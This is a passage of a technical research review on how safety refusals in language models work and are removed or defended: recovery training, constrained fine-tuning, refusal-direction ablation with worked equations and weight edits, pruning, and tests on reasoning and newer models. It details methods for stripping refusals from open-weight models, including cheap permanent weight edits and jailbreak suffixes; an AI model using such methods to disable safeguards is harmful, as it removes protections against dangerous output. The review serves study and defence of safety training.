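| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

Recovery training clearly works, but a model trained on openings of up to 5 tokens had little protection against openings of 40. It seems to have learned to refuse near the start of an answer rather than whenever the answer becomes harmful. Training on openings of up to 100 tokens carried over fairly well to openings of 160.

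Recovery training did little harm to the model's other abilities. Its MMLU score barely changed, and the share of its answers that a judge preferred to those of a reference model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training also helped, though less, against attacks that do not set the first words of the answer. The success rate of one such attack, which disguises harmful requests as programming tasks, fell from 82.5% to 53.5%.

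Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still raised the harmfulness rate of the model with recovery training to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original model. The depth of alignment therefore explains only part of why fine-tuning weakens refusals. Co-author Prateek Mittal says in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary but not sufficient for robust defences.

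### Limiting change to the first tokens

The other remedy that Qi and colleagues tried leaves the model as it is and changes how people fine-tune it. It replaces the usual loss at each token position t with

(2/βₜ) × log(1 + exp(βₜΔₜ))

where Δₜ = log p₀(yₜ) − log p(yₜ). Here p₀(yₜ) is the probability that the original safety-trained model gives to the target token, and p(yₜ) is the probability that the model in training gives to it. The number βₜ sets how tightly the new model has to stay near the original at that position.

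This loss multiplies each token's usual gradient by 2/(1 + exp(−βₜΔₜ)). The two models are identical when training starts, so the factor is 1. Once training has made a token ten times as likely as it was originally, the factor falls to 0.02 if βₜ is 2, and training on that token almost stops. If βₜ is 0.1, the factor is still 0.89 and training continues nearly as usual. The researchers set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

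After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7b-Chat had a harmfulness rate of 4.6% with the constraint and 88.9% without it. For the Gemma model, the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. The Llama model learned harmless tasks almost as well with the constraint as without it, though its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Varying the constraint gives the best evidence that the early tokens matter. A weak constraint at every position left the harmfulness rate at 86.2%, while a strong one cut it to 0.5% but left the model scoring only 2.1% on GSM8K. Protecting only the first five tokens provided most of the safety benefit and preserved most of what the model learned.

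The constraint protects a model only if the person doing the fine-tuning uses it. A company could build it into its own fine-tuning service, but people who download an open-weight model can leave it out. The constraint was also less effective when training began without a gradual increase in the size of the updates, with the harmfulness rate rising to 29.1%.

### Why refusal training stays near the surface

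To explain why training on whole refusals changes mainly their beginnings, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* that the training signal weakens with position, partly because early tokens influence everything after them. In their measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, the KL divergence from the base model fell from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at later ones, so refusal training had still changed the later tokens to some extent.

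Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a simpler reason, which is that the base model already knows how to finish a refusal. If it gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, they prove that the gradient of the next-token probabilities at those positions is smaller than

C × √(2ε)

where C is a limit on how strongly the weights affect the model's raw scores. As ε approaches zero, there is nothing left to learn. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token did rise sharply after the opening, but only to around one half. The proof therefore describes an idealised version of what happens in real models. Lyu and colleagues also point out that a model tends to continue harmful text wherever it begins, so a model needs to be able to stop at any point in an answer.

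Safety training can also affect an answer beyond its first few words. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared training in stages with a standard method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly, averaged over three models. Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, had a model reassess the request and its own answer as it wrote, which added less than 20% overhead.

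A model whose refusals are shallow can still recognise harm. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), internal signs of recognition become clearer the further a model gets into a harmful answer, if researchers insert the kind of marker that normally opens the model's turn and look for the signs there. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) found such signs even earlier, while a medical model was still reading the request. They appeared in 11 of 14 requests that the model went on to refuse, in six harmful requests that it answered, and in none of 20 harmless ones. Signs of refusal mostly emerged only as the answer began. The samples are small, but they suggest that recognising a harmful request and refusing it are separate steps. This fits the finding of Guo and colleagues that fine-tuning can remove the refusal and leave the recognition.

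### Protecting particular tokens

The constraint on early tokens worked less well on newer models. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested it in a harder setting, with 500 harmful examples among 4,500 mathematics problems. They compared it with their own method, which protects 50 particular tokens wherever they occur in an answer. The table gives the share of harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, that each model answered unsafely.

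| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Early tokens protected | 50 tokens protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.0% | 94.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.5% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 16.0% | 77.0% | 34.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 0.0% | 86.0% | 42.5% | 14.5% |

Wang and colleagues chose the tokens by having a safety-trained model answer harmful requests and finding tokens that it gave more probability than its base model did, averaged over all positions. The list includes punctuation and everyday words as well as words for declining. Their training adds a penalty to the usual loss. This penalty is the KL divergence between the original model and the model being trained, computed over these 50 tokens alone.

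They also raised and lowered the probability of the 50 tokens in Qwen2.5-7B. Raising it cut the share of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the probability of random tokens had almost no effect. Blocking the 50 tokens entirely increased the share only to 41.5%. These tokens can evidently cause refusals, but the smaller effect of blocking them is weak evidence that refusals depend on them.

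Most of the method's success comes from correcting a problem that shallow alignment creates, rather than from the choice of tokens. In a version of the experiment with news classification, a penalty over the whole vocabulary left 73.0% of answers unsafe. Restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens lowered this to 69.0%, giving more weight to the most distinctive tokens lowered it to 51.5%, and adding the correction lowered it to 10.5%. The correction is needed because the original model's tendency to refuse weakens as it processes a harmful training example, which makes it a poor standard for the new model. Wang and colleagues therefore blended in the original model's predictions when given the answer so far but not the request. This worked about equally well whether the correction was strongest over the first 8 tokens or the first 128, which fits the idea that the opening matters most.

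### Models that reason before they answer

All of this concerns models that answer immediately. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, often a long one, so hundreds of tokens may already have influenced the answer by the time it begins.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested how much the chain of thought affects refusal in four open-weight models. For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline requests, they generated five chains of thought and five answers from each chain. A judge scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the outcome were fixed before the reasoning began, scores for answers from different chains should vary no more than scores for answers from the same chain.

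Answers from different chains varied more than answers from the same chain. In a version of Llama 8B trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the average standard deviation was 0.212 across all the answers to a request and 0.108 among answers from the same chain. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 0.045 and 0.003. Some drop would occur by chance, because a group of five answers usually varies less than a pool of 25. The results for individual requests are more convincing. For one request, three chains led the Llama model to refuse in all ten continuations, and the other two led it to comply fully in all ten.

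To find where in the reasoning the outcome is settled, Yamaguchi and colleagues chose 32 such requests for each of two models. They kept the first sentence of a chain of thought, then the first two, and so on, and had the model write the rest ten times from each point. In the Llama model, the outcome was often settled after the first sentence. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to consistently opposite results, and the same sentences had broadly similar effects in another model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about its safety policies, the outcome was settled gradually. The two models also differ in size, so the training may not be the only reason for the difference.

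In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse. In reasoning models with poor safety records, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high during the reasoning and dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Models with better records showed little or no drop. Weakening about 3% of the attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens, brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%, so the poorly performing models still had most of what they needed to refuse.

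Yin and colleagues studied the same Llama model and found that the first sentence of its reasoning often determined whether it refused. Both results can be true if the classifier was partly detecting harmful requests, not just upcoming refusals. Signs of concern appeared in the medical model even for requests it went on to answer. On this interpretation, the sharp drop marks the point where recognizing harm stops affecting the output, though the reasoning may have made that likely much earlier.

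The claim that refusal depends on the first few words of the answer therefore does not carry over to reasoning models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning mostly determines whether the model refuses before the answer begins. Earlier text still shapes what follows, however, and in models trained by imitation, refusal seems to be most sensitive to the start of the reasoning instead. Yamaguchi and colleagues also found directional ablation less reliable in reasoning models than in models that answer directly.

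Reasoning also makes hidden knowledge harder to measure. Yamaguchi and colleagues scored only the final answers, which is reasonable in a study of refusal. In a hazard test, however, a model might work out a correct answer in its reasoning and then decline to give it. An evaluator who read only the final answer would record a refusal and miss evidence that the model had the knowledge.

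## Refusal as a direction in the model's activations

Refusal training affects a model's activations as well as the first words of its answers. A chat model's activations for harmful requests differ from those for harmless ones along roughly the same direction, whatever the topic. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues suppressed most refusals in a range of open-weight models by removing that direction (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024). Later work has confirmed that a single direction can control refusal in many models, but it has also found many other directions that can do so. Researchers still disagree about what the original direction represents.

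### Finding and removing the direction

The procedure compares two sets of prompts, one harmful and one harmless. Researchers run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream shortly before the answer begins. If μ is the average activation for the harmful prompts and ν the average for the harmless ones, the difference in means is

r = μ − ν

Averaging cancels most of what makes one prompt unlike another. Whatever sets the harmful prompts apart as a group remains in r, including any difference in topic or style between the two sets. Dividing r by its length gives a direction of length one:

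r̂ = r / ‖r‖

Each layer yields a different r, so Arditi and colleagues computed many candidates for each model and kept the one that best suppressed refusals when removed and caused them when added, while changing little else. The "single direction" in their title refers to this selected candidate.

The product r̂·h is a single number that measures how far an activation h extends along the refusal direction. Directional ablation subtracts that component at every layer and every token:

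h′ = h − (r̂·h)r̂

Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the harmful prompts average (3, 1) and the harmless ones (1, 1). Then

r = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0)

r̂ = (2, 0) / 2 = (1, 0)

Now a new harmful prompt produces the activation (2.8, 0.7). Its component along r̂ is 2.8, so ablation gives

h′ = (2.8, 0.7) − 2.8 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.7)

The second number, which might encode the subject of the request, stays the same. Researchers can also do the reverse and add r to the activations for a harmless prompt. In the example, this moves the harmless average from (1, 1) to (3, 1), which is the harmful average.

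Arditi and colleagues show that permanently editing the weights is mathematically equivalent to ablating r̂ at run time. The edit prevents every part of the model from writing along r̂, so the residual stream never has a component in that direction. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at less than $5, compared with up to $200 for the fine-tuning by Lermen and colleagues.

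Ablation also gives cleaner evidence of prior knowledge than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on even ten harmful examples trains the model on ten harmful answers, while ablation doesn't train it on any. The edit depends on a single list of a few thousand numbers, averaged over requests about many subjects, so if the edited model correctly answers a question it used to refuse, the facts can hardly have come from the edit.

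### Where zero lies

In the two-dimensional example, harmless prompts have a value of 1 along the refusal direction, but ablation sets this value to 0 for every prompt. This moves the harmful prompt past the harmless group, to a point where neither group normally lies. It also moves a harmless prompt from (1, 1) to (0, 1), although that prompt needed no correction.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that there is no reason to treat zero as the absence of refusal. Their correction puts back the component that harmless prompts have on average:

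h′ = h − (r̂·h)r̂ + (r̂·ν)r̂

In the example, r̂·ν is 1, so (2.8, 0.7) becomes (1, 0.7). A function that includes a constant term like this is called affine. Marshall and colleagues also add an adjustable multiple of r. A multiple of 0 sets the activation's component along r to the harmless average, and a multiple of 1 sets it to the harmful average. Adding r alone gives less control because it shifts every activation by the same amount, wherever it started.

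In tests on ten open-weight models, the affine method made the most difference in one from the RWKV family, which is a recurrent network and not a transformer like the others discussed so far. Ordinary ablation made this model produce gibberish, while the affine method produced coherent text. Ablation was a much stronger intervention in the RWKV model than in Llama 2, which may explain why the overshoot had gone unnoticed. However, *COSMIC* (2025) notes that the affine method edits a single layer, whereas ordinary ablation edits many, and editing fewer layers might by itself do less damage.

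### Results in thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating r sharply reduced the refusals, and a separate safety classifier labeled many of the new answers unsafe. Adding r made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

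They also tested six of the models on a standard set of 159 harmful requests. The table shows the share of these requests that each model answered harmfully, with and without its default system prompt.

| Model | Unmodified | Ablated, with standing instruction | Ablated, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
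| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The instruction made little difference to the Qwen models, but it restored most of the protection in the Llama 2 models. Llama 2's instruction contains explicit safety guidelines, unlike Qwen's, but further tests suggested that this only partly explains the difference and that the two families may respond differently to standing instructions in general. An evaluator who tested an ablated Llama-2 70B only with its default instruction would have wrongly concluded that ablation hardly worked.

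General abilities changed little. In the largest model of each family, scores changed by −1.4 to +0.1 percentage points on MMLU and by −0.7 to +1.5 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Scores on it fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models. Its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, and a safety-trained model may decline or hedge on these subjects, so removing refusals could lower the score without any loss of knowledge. Later studies have found larger losses of ability in some models.

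Ablation left the models' general knowledge largely intact, but as in the 2023 fine-tuning experiments, nobody checked whether the answers to the harmful requests were correct.

### What "necessary and sufficient" means

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal, meaning that the models stop refusing when it is removed and refuse requests they would otherwise answer when it is added. Both claims describe how particular models responded to particular interventions, and both have exceptions. Even after ablation, Llama-2 70B with its system prompt gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of requests.

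Calling the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal also doesn't imply that it is unique. A lamp wired to two switches in series goes out when either one opens, so both switches are necessary. Nor does sufficiency show that ordinary refusals depend on the direction, since adding a large vector at every token can force a refusal even if ordinary refusals arise in some other way. The rest of the model is also still needed to turn the altered activations into words.

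Some evidence suggests that models use the direction in normal operation. Appending certain meaningless strings of text to a harmful request stops a model from refusing it. In the smallest Qwen model, one such string reduced the component along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless prompts, while random strings of the same length left it high. Changing only the prompt thus seems to affect the same direction. However, that experiment covered one model and one string, and Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof. They also leave open whether the direction represents refusal or something related, such as harm or danger.

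### Cones of directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used an optimisation algorithm to search for refusal directions directly, instead of taking the average difference between the model's activations on two sets of prompts. A direction qualified if adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely, and if ablating it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its behaviour on harmless ones.

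They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. Let b₁ to bₙ be directions of length one, each perpendicular to all the others. The cone is the set of all combinations

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

In two dimensions, the cone is a quarter of the plane. The weights λᵢ cannot be negative because a negative weight would reduce refusal. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, the search found cones of up to five dimensions. Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone, and as the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions worked poorly. This decline was smaller in the larger Qwen models than in the smaller ones, perhaps because their activations have more room for separate directions.

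Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. Ablating one in an early layer sometimes weakened another in later layers, because each layer's computation mixes its inputs. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence, which requires that ablating one direction not change the other's strength at any layer. Several directions nearly met it. Individually, they suppressed refusals less well than the difference in means, but their effects accumulated. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more together worked better than ablating the difference in means.

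They conclude that several distinct mechanisms produce refusal. One reason for caution is that the search depended partly on the earlier work. It optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which came from models whose difference-in-means direction had already been ablated.

### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some categories concerned crime or hate speech, while others covered requests that were incomplete, that the model had no means of fulfilling, or that treated the model as a person.

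In the Gemma model, the cosine similarity between these 11 directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. But adding any one of them to the model's activations had nearly the same effect, raising refusals to at least 92% on harmful requests and 93% on harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording. Directions from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while safety directions produced warnings about harm or illegality. Differences in strength would be hard to see with refusal rates this close to 100%, and the directions from non-safety categories did take effect slightly more gradually.

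Ablation produced a different pattern. The table shows how many requests a model refused before ablation but not after. The mixed direction comes from prompts drawn from all 11 categories.

| Model | 11 separate directions | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 0.9–73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 14.1–39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 0.0–14.1% | 81.1% |

Directions from single categories therefore transferred poorly, while one direction averaged over many kinds of refusal removed most of them. The low figures are hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper, where ablating a safety direction sharply reduced safety refusals and left 30–50% of the other kinds in place. The mix of requests in each test may explain part of the difference.

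To see what the directions had in common, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few active features from a very large set. The refusal categories shared a core of features but also had specialised ones, such as those for legal disclaimers. On this account, each of the 11 directions is a different blend of the shared core and its own specialised features, and mixing the categories averages out the specialised features.

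Son and colleagues likewise found that adding either their direction for unanswerable questions or their direction for unsafe ones generally increased refusals, and that the model gave different reasons for refusing depending on which direction they added. The effect was strongest in Llama models and weakest in Gemma models.

### Why many directions can act as one control

These results are compatible if refusal depends on the sum of contributions from many directions. In a toy example, a later layer adds the two numbers in an activation, and the model refuses when the total exceeds 4. Harmful prompts produce the activation (3, 3) and harmless ones produce (1, 1).

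| Prompt | Intervention | Activation | Total | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | None | (3, 3) | 6 | Refusal |
| Harmful | Ablate first axis | (0, 3) | 3 | Answer |
| Harmful | Ablate second axis | (3, 0) | 3 | Answer |
| Harmless | None | (1, 1) | 2 | Answer |
| Harmless | Add 3 along first axis | (4, 1) | 5 | Refusal |
| Harmless | Add 3 along second axis | (1, 4) | 5 | Refusal |

The axes are perpendicular, but each is "necessary and sufficient" in Arditi and colleagues' sense. So is every direction between them, which makes the whole quarter-plane a concept cone. The difference in means, (2, 2), runs along the middle of the cone and is the most effective direction to ablate, because ablating it takes (3, 3) to (0, 0). If five perpendicular directions contributed equally to the total, each would have a cosine similarity of 1/√5, or about 0.45, to the direction of their sum.

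The same example suggests why the 11 directions worked so much better when added than when ablated. If the harmful prompts sit farther out, at (5, 5), ablating one axis leaves a total of 5 and the model still refuses, while ablating the middle direction still brings the total to 0. A researcher can make up for a poorly aligned direction by adding more of it, but ablation can only remove the activations' existing component along that direction.

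Ablating both axes from (5, 5) also works where ablating one fails, even though the example has only one mechanism. The cumulative effect that Wollschläger and colleagues observed is therefore weaker evidence for several mechanisms than it might seem, because one mechanism with several independent inputs would also produce it. Real models are far more complicated than a sum of two numbers, and experiments so far have not settled whether refusal depends on one mechanism or several.

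An evaluator testing for hazards needs to know how many directions to remove. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They call a behaviour one-dimensional if a single direction is enough both to cause and to suppress it and further directions add little. Safety refusals met that definition in both models. Three extraction methods gave different but similarly effective directions. Unlike in Llama 2, ablation still worked when the models were explicitly instructed to refuse harmful requests.

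Refusals unrelated to safety were harder to control. When the researchers told a model to refuse everything and then asked it about topics such as nuclear fission and fusion, even five directions did not reliably account for its refusals. In the Qwen model, ablating three or more directions also began to make the answers incoherent. The single-direction result therefore applies to the refusals that safety training produces, which are the ones a hazard test has to bypass, but not to every kind of refusal. Prompt format can also matter. Arditi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a direction derived from multiple-choice questions did not control refusal in long answers.

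### Recognising harm and refusing

Comparing harmful with harmless prompts cannot show whether the resulting direction represents refusal or harm, because a safety-trained model refuses nearly all of the harmful prompts and answers nearly all of the harmless ones. To separate the two, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused.

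Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the answer, which are separated by a few formatting tokens. At the end of the request, activations for a harmful prompt resembled those for other harmful prompts, even if the model went on to answer it. Just before the answer, activations for the harmful prompts that the model answered resembled those for harmless prompts that it answered. The activations seem to reflect mainly whether the request is harmful at the first point and whether the model will refuse at the second. In Llama 2, the directions computed at the two points had a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

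Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone cannot distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the models whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as one about baking a cake, the models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

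That last result proves little on its own, since a refusal might also begin with "No". The same test on harmful requests is more informative. The models normally answered "Certainly" for these requests, and adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". If the direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely. Instead, it seems to push the model towards words of refusal, even when this means calling a dangerous request harmless.

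Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on its internal signal of harmfulness. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that training can disrupt a model's refusals without removing its ability to recognize harm. The signal can also help detect harmful requests. On a set of requests that used persuasion to get around refusals, a detector built on Qwen2's activations classified 75% correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained for this task.

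*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) cites work by Petrov, who compared harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topics and obtained no direction that controlled refusal. This makes the difference in means harder to interpret, because matching the topics should have helped if the method simply isolated refusal. Safety-trained models may already lean towards refusing harmless questions about dangerous subjects, in which case the subtraction would cancel the component the researcher is looking for. The usual direction may also owe some of its effect to differences in topic.

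### Producing a harmful answer

Suppressing a refusal does not explain how a model then produces the answer. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights responsible by setting some of them to zero, a technique known as pruning. They gave each weight W the score

I = W × ∂L/∂W

where L is the model's loss on a harmful answer, or −log of the probability it gives that answer. Setting W to zero changes the loss by approximately −I, so a negative score marks a weight whose removal would make the harmful answer less likely. They averaged the scores over many answers, selected the weights with the most negative averages and spared any that mattered for ordinary tasks.

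Pruning about 0.0005–0.001% of the weights greatly reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers used strong methods to get past refusals. In a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights. The models kept most of their general abilities, but they followed instructions less well and became more likely to refuse. Pruning weights chosen using answers about malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harmful answer appear to depend partly on the same weights.

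The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger. Pruning the weights behind refusal instead removed refusals but left the ability to produce harmful answers. Refusal and this ability therefore depend on largely separate sets of weights. This fits the view that refusal blocks an ability that exists independently of it, and helps to explain how changing a single direction can stop refusals without much effect on anything else.

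However, refusal training does seem to change more than whether a model refuses. In Llama and Qwen models, pruning could remove harmful answers with less damage to other abilities after alignment training than before it. Across a series of checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B, this separation between harmful and other abilities developed during post-training, especially once the developers began training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training may therefore have reorganised some of a model's weights even when the change in its behaviour looks superficial.

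These experiments also make it harder to infer from a bad answer that a model lacks knowledge. When Orgad and colleagues removed both the refusals and the weights behind harmful answers, the models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text, which an evaluator might have taken for ignorance. But fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the answers, so much of the knowledge must have survived, although some of the restored answers had the form of a harmful response without its substance. Pruning is artificial damage, and there is no reason to expect it in an ordinary safety-trained model. The pruned weights are also necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient, since a model with only those weights would produce nothing.

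### Ablation in reasoning models

Ablation is less reliable in reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed two refusal directions for each of their four models, one from activations at the end of the prompt and one from those during the reasoning. The table gives the refusal rates on 487 harmful or borderline requests before and after ablating each direction. A request counts as refused if its answers averaged below 0.4 on the 0-to-1 compliance scale.

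| Model | Before | Prompt direction ablated | Reasoning direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

Refusals clearly fell in all four models, but many of the requests were borderline, and two of the models had answered most of them before ablation. Results were more mixed on 24 requests that all four had consistently refused. Ablating the prompt direction gave an average score of 0.82 in the distilled Qwen model but only 0.29 in the distilled Llama model. Ablating the reasoning direction raised the Llama model's score to 0.89. For Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, neither ablation raised the average much above 0.6.

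The two directions generally had low cosine similarity, so a reasoning model may represent refusal differently when reading a request than when reasoning about it. If so, an evaluator could easily remove only part of the model's tendency to refuse. But the many-directions results show that two directions can differ widely and still act on the same mechanism.

Ablation also did more damage than in the older chat models. Scores on difficult mathematics, science and reasoning tests typically fell by 5–30% of their original value. GPT-OSS-20B was the most fragile. With the prompt direction ablated, about 40% of its responses to the 24 requests never reached an answer, in some cases because the reasoning looped or became gibberish. Almost all the rest complied in full. Yamaguchi and colleagues scored the unfinished responses as zero, the same as a refusal, which guards against overstating the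 method's success. In a test of knowledge, the same rule would count these breakdowns as a lack of knowledge.

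## Whether newer models and special training make refusal harder to remove

Most of the results so far concern models released in 2023 and 2024, several of which used the same few phrases for almost every refusal. Their refusals may have been fragile because of how developers trained models at the time, rather than because refusal training is inherently fragile. Ablation was less reliable in the reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested. Researchers have studied this question by comparing older and newer releases from the same developers, and by training models specifically to keep their refusals.

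### Five pairs of releases

Richard Young's *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* tested a claim that directional ablation works on older models but increasingly fails on the latest ones. The claim came from the developer of a rival removal method. ("Abliteration" is an informal name for ablation by a permanent edit of the weights.) Young used five pairs of open-weight models, with the newer model in each pair released 9 to 23 months after the older one.

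Young edited every model with several direction-based methods, which remove one direction or a few, and with the rival method, which fits a larger correction to the weights. For each combination of model and method, an automated search tried a fixed number of edits and picked the one that left the fewest refusals without changing the model's responses to harmless prompts by more than a set limit. Young then tested each edited model on 972 harmful prompts that the search had not used, and an automatic judge classified each answer as a refusal or not.

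The table shows how often the unedited models refused and how many percentage points more often the newer model refused than the older one after editing.

| Pair | Unedited, older | Unedited, newer | Difference after direction-based removal | Difference after rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (32B, 27B) | 76.8% | 89.9% | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma (27B, 31B) | 88.3% | 89.3% | +4.7 | −26.0 |
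| OLMo (32B, 32B) | 83.2% | 84.1% | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small (22B, 24B) | 55.7% | 73.6% | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Small Qwen (7B, 4B) | 72.1% | 88.5% | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The OLMo pair supports the claim best. The two models refused about equally often before editing, but the newer one kept far more of its refusals after direction-based removal. The rival method worked about as well on both models, so the newer model's refusals were harder to remove along a few directions, but not in general.

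Before editing, the newer model in each of the two Qwen pairs and the Mistral Small pair refused 13 to 18 points more than the older one. This initial gap could account for much of the difference that remained in the Qwen pairs after editing. In the Mistral Small pair the gap disappeared, which suggests that removal was, if anything, more effective on the newer model.

Whether refusal is harder to remove from the newer Gemma model than from the older one depends on the prompts. Young compiled 200 of the 972 prompts, all requests for malicious code, and took the rest from public test sets. After direction-based removal, the newer model refused 49.3 points more than the older one on the code requests but 6.8 points less on the public sets. Across all prompts, it refused 4.7 points more. One of the edits to the newer model failed outright, and leaving it out changes the overall difference from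 +4.7 to −1.1 points.

The results also vary by chance. When Young repeated the search on the small Qwen pair with a different random seed, residual refusal changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. Allowing for this much variation, the OLMo increase was the only difference in direction-based removal that stood out in both of Young's statistical models. Newer releases also differ from older ones in architecture, which can make the same edit less complete even if refusal training has not changed. For one removal method, correcting for one such architectural feature reduced the OLMo gap only from 61 to 57 points, so that feature explains little of the gap.

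### Why a fixed search sets no floor

Each of these figures describes the best edit that a limited search happened to find. Let R(b) be the lowest residual refusal found with a search budget b, and R* the lowest that any edit could reach. A larger search can include everything in a smaller one, so

R* ≤ R(b)

and R(b) can only fall as b grows. Young's figures are therefore upper limits on how much refusal would survive a more determined effort.

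Edited models that other people had already published show that more refusal can be removed than the study managed, even from the model that had looked most resistant to direction-based removal. One public version of the newer large Qwen model refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% for the best version in the study. For the newer OLMo model, the figures were 0.7% and 10.8%. These public versions differed more from the original models on harmless prompts than the study's versions did, but their average scores on ability tests changed by no more than one point.

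### Spreading the refusal signal

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers a possible explanation for the OLMo result, based on an older model in that family with only one billion parameters. When the refusals in the training data keep opening with the same words, the first token pushes the weights in similar directions each time, and the refusal signal ends up in a few dimensions. Varied openings can spread it out. The measure used for this is the stable rank,

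(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

where the σ's are the strengths of a set of changes along perpendicular directions and σ₁ is the largest. If all the changes lie along one direction, the stable rank is 1. If they are equally strong along five directions, it is 5, and ablating one of those directions leaves four fifths of the total in place.

Labunets found that varying how refusals begin could raise the stable rank of both the gradients and the changes in activations, making refusals harder to ablate. If this holds in larger models, stock opening phrases would help explain both why refusal depends so much on the first few words of an answer and why a single direction controls it. Young did not measure the rank of the signal in the larger OLMo models, so the link between the two results remains a guess.

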